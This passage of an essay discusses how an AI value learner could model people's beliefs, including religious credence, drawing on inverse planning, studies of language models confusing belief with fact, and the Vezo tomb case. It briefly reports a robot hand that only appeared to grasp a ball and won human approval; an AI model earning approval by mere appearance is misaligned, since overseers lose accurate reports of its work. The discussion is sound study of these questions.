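A learner never has to represent two attitudes just to fit the behaviour it has already seen. Rawat and Rust mention a trivial method that always works, which is to take the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action and call that the reward. During the call, the shopkeeper's reward would be −0.05 for giving and −3.00 for keeping the money. These rewards reproduce his behaviour perfectly, but they don't explain it or help predict what he will do on a pilgrimage. So the reason to represent two attitudes, if there is one, must be to predict behaviour in new settings or to understand what people want.

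The best argument for including a second attitude is that one label could predict several things. If Van Leeuwen is right about which properties go together, a learner that detects the shopkeeper's belief lapsing after the call can also predict that he won't rely on it when he estimates his chances of being caught cheating, and won't give it up when evidence counts against it. A learner that only lets his utilities vary with the setting has to learn each of these facts separately. Its model looks simpler for one choice but may need more parts overall. The advantage of a second attitude depends on the properties clustering, which nobody has yet shown.

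Adding the right structure can matter a great deal. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) compares two versions of a language for modelling how people reason about other minds. One can represent what a person "thinks", and the other only what she "knows". Suppose a friend sees a sweet box that contains a pencil and has to guess what is inside. In the first version, it is easy to write a model in which the friend guesses sweets. In the second, the closest working model gives the friend the observer's knowledge, so the friend guesses a pencil.

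A learner that can't represent religious credence could be limited in a similar way, though less severely. The poorer language can't express the friend's mistake at all, whereas a learner that represents only one kind of belief can express the shopkeeper's change of behaviour in several ways. If Van Leeuwen is right, the learner would lack only the best description of that change.

It also isn't clear that the missing structure is an attitude. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) built a learner that infers what people pay attention to. In a simple driving game where cars slip on ice and may hit something, some simulated drivers tend not to notice the ice when they plan, so they drive straight over it.

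A standard learner assumes that drivers take everything into account, so it must infer that these drivers like ice. Banerjee and colleagues let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust how random and how patient it assumed the drivers were, but it still reproduced their behaviour badly. The drivers had crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but its imitation mostly avoided one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The learner that allowed for inattention did much better.

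This supports adding structure to a value learner, because adjusting the rewards was not enough. But Banerjee and colleagues added attention, which would also explain why a shopkeeper forgets about God between prayers. Attention also applies to everything else people do, from driving to buying milk. A designer who could add only one kind of structure would do better to start with attention.

Even attention is hard to infer. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the learner estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful that nearly every driver watches out for one, whatever their tendencies. The same might be true of religion. If almost everyone behaves honestly when the police are nearby, we can learn little from their behaviour there about whether they are thinking of God. Banerjee and colleagues also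 told the learner what the drivers wanted and tested it only on simulated drivers, even when they used real traffic scenes. Inferring wants and attention together, which the shopkeeper's case requires, remains for future work.

The other argument for a second attitude comes from what people say. Suppose the shopkeeper tells the learner, "I believe that God is always watching." If the learner takes this to mean a 95% probability in every setting, and assumes that his values don't change, it must predict that he always gives at the same rate. If it observes him equally often during and after the call, its best estimate of that rate is 70%, which is wrong both times. It could predict better by inferring that he stops caring about God when the call ends, or that he was lying. A learner that represents two attitudes could treat him as sincere and still predict that he will give less after the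 call.

A learner that allowed for forgetting could do this too, but it would treat "I believe" as a report of a probability. Vesga and colleagues found that people take the phrase to convey more than that. A learner could at least treat the verb as weak evidence of how readily the speaker will change his mind.

So the case that a value learner must represent two attitudes isn't strong at present. It should allow a belief's influence to vary between settings, since there is fairly good evidence that this sometimes happens. It should attribute that variation to a second attitude only if doing so improves its predictions about people and settings it hasn't seen. Designers can test this by building versions with and without the second attitude.

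### Telling a language model what you believe

A value learner that reads or listens to people will probably use a language model. That model has to recognise that a person holds a belief, even a false one, before it can work out what kind of belief it is.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a Nature Asia press release, describes a study in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. When a user said "I believe that…" and the claim was false, models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the belief than when the claim was true. They tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", false claims reduced the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%. So these models could keep track of a false belief, but often failed to when it was the user's.

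Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested whether the user's wording matters. They gave ten models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 different phrasings. A typical question was "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer is always yes. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones when the user said "I believe", 49 points lower for "I am certain", and 50 points lower for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points lower for true claims, apparently because the models avoided confirming that anyone doubted them.

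The models seem to have judged whether the claim was true instead of answering the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25% of the time and the rest 76%. To test whether checking the facts caused the mistakes, Nguyen and Salim also told the models not to do it. Average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling the models to check the facts lowered it to 37%.

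They also tried to reduce how much attention the models paid to the claim while answering. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% and barely affected its ability to say whether the claims were true. It had little or mixed effect on the other models. A plain instruction worked better, which suggests that the models could already do the task. Nguyen and Salim tested only models whose weights are public, so the leading closed models may behave differently.

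These experiments test whether a model can separate what a user believes from what is true, not whether it can separate two ways of believing. All the claims were clearly true or clearly false, unlike "God is watching." The differences between phrasings concern whether the model confirms the user's words, not what it expects the user to do.

For a more relevant test, researchers could give a model the stories about Alex and Blaine, ask which of them would change their mind or which had given money to scientists, and compare its answers with those of participants in the original studies. But agreement would show only that the model had learned how people talk about belief. To find out whether it represented believers accurately, researchers would have to check its predictions against what believers did.

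### Correcting a person's beliefs

A system that treats every false belief as a mistake to correct may misjudge what the believer wants, yet many accounts of people's real interests begin by correcting false beliefs. The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and was in a good state of mind to choose. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, that is what is good for him.

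In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on people's extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, he really wants box B.

This is clearly right about the diamond, but it is harder to apply to someone who in one sense already knows the facts. Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky weren't writing about religious credence, and Van Leeuwen's theory isn't about people's real interests, so combining their work with his again takes some new reasoning.

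Suppose a Vezo woman says that her dead father can't hear or know anything, which is what many adults told Astuti and Harris about a dead man. She is also saving to build him a concrete tomb, because the ancestors want one. Suppose too, for the sake of argument, that ancestral spirits don't exist and that an AI system helping her manage her money knows this. Should it help her save for the tomb?

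Tombs are expensive. *Working for the dead* (Astuti 1995) describes a family that replaced a wooden fence and crosses with concrete ones. The organisers paid about 550,000 Malagasy francs, enough to buy nine canoes or four large bulls. They endlessly discussed how to save the money from their fishing, which was hard because, according to Astuti, an inability to manage money is basic to Vezo identity.

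People have several reasons for doing this work. If they neglect it, they expect the ancestors to send dreams and minor illnesses, and eventually to kill someone. Old people also like to think that a baby in the family will one day be able to read their names on the concrete. And the builders are proud of a good fence. Three times, men called Astuti over to admire one, and she gathered that asking what was good about it would have been offensive.

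Suppose the woman has a factual belief that her father's spirit can make her children ill. (She can hold this belief and still think that his body feels nothing.) Under the accounts of Harsanyi, Railton and Yudkowsky, the system should set the belief aside, so whether she really wants the tomb depends on her other reasons for it. Say that she gives up five units of utility for the tomb and expects eight units of benefit from it. If six of those eight come from keeping her father's spirit content, only two are left after the correction, and she doesn't really want the tomb. She does really want it if only two come from the spirit, because the remaining six are more than the five she gives up.

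Her savings don't reveal which division is right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) analyses a problem of this form. In an earlier experiment, people watched a video of a robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A learner that knows what they believed can conclude that they value the hand grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

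In Lang and Forré's theory, a person's approval is the sum of the features she thinks are present, each weighted by how much she values it. Even a learner with a full and accurate record of her beliefs may be unable to recover the weights. If she thinks that every tomb both pleases the ancestors and preserves a name, her approval of tombs reveals only the sum of the two values. To separate them, the learner needs a case where she thinks only one feature is present, such as a monument that preserves the name but that the ancestors would dislike. The sum is enough to predict whether she will build an ordinary tomb, but it isn't enough when someone wants to correct one of her beliefs.

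Now suppose that Van Leeuwen's theory describes her: she factually believes her father is gone but holds a religious credence that he wants a tomb. She already believes what the system would tell her, so Harsanyi's informed version of her learns nothing new about her father and may want the tomb as much as ever. To remove the desire, the system would have to remove the credence, which is different from informing her. Railton also requires a person to be free of errors in reasoning, but it is unclear whether a credence is an error. Yudkowsky's proposal depends partly on who she wishes to be, and she may well wish to be someone who looks after her ancestors.

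A value learner shouldn't assume that her answer about the corpse is her real view and the one about the tomb a lapse from it. Astuti reports that Vezo people believe in the survival of the spirit in some contexts and not in others, and that this doesn't make the power of the ancestors any less compelling to them. If the system relied on the first answer, it would need a reason to trust that context more than the cemetery.

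The fear also counts against treating her attitude as a credence. Van Leeuwen describes credence as reverent, but Astuti writes that people work for the dead under duress as well as from duty, and hope a durable tomb will keep the dead at a distance. A woman who builds one for that reason might be delighted to learn that nobody in the cemetery can hurt her children. If the system treated her belief as sacred and left it alone, she could spend the price of several canoes on protection she didn't need.

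Some Vezo adults don't believe that the spirit survives at all. If they want tombs as much as their neighbours do, fear of the ancestors probably isn't the main reason people want them. But their contributions alone won't show how much they want tombs, because families record what each person has paid and reproach those who pay nothing. It would be better to ask these adults in private what sort of tomb they would choose if their relatives never found out what it cost.

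The system might not need to settle the question before it acts. It could tell the woman what it thinks about the ancestors, give its reasons, and help her with whatever she decides. If she has a factual belief and finds its reasons convincing, she may spend the money on a canoe instead. If she has a credence, she will probably build the tomb, and on Harsanyi's account she has lost nothing. But she may also build it because she trusts her elders more than a machine, as Levy would expect, so the system couldn't infer a credence from her decision to build.

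Leaving the decision to her is reasonable because the money is largely hers and a tomb does nobody much harm. The same policy would be a bad one for the father who refuses his daughter insulin. If he listened to the medical facts and still refused, she could die while the system respected his decision.
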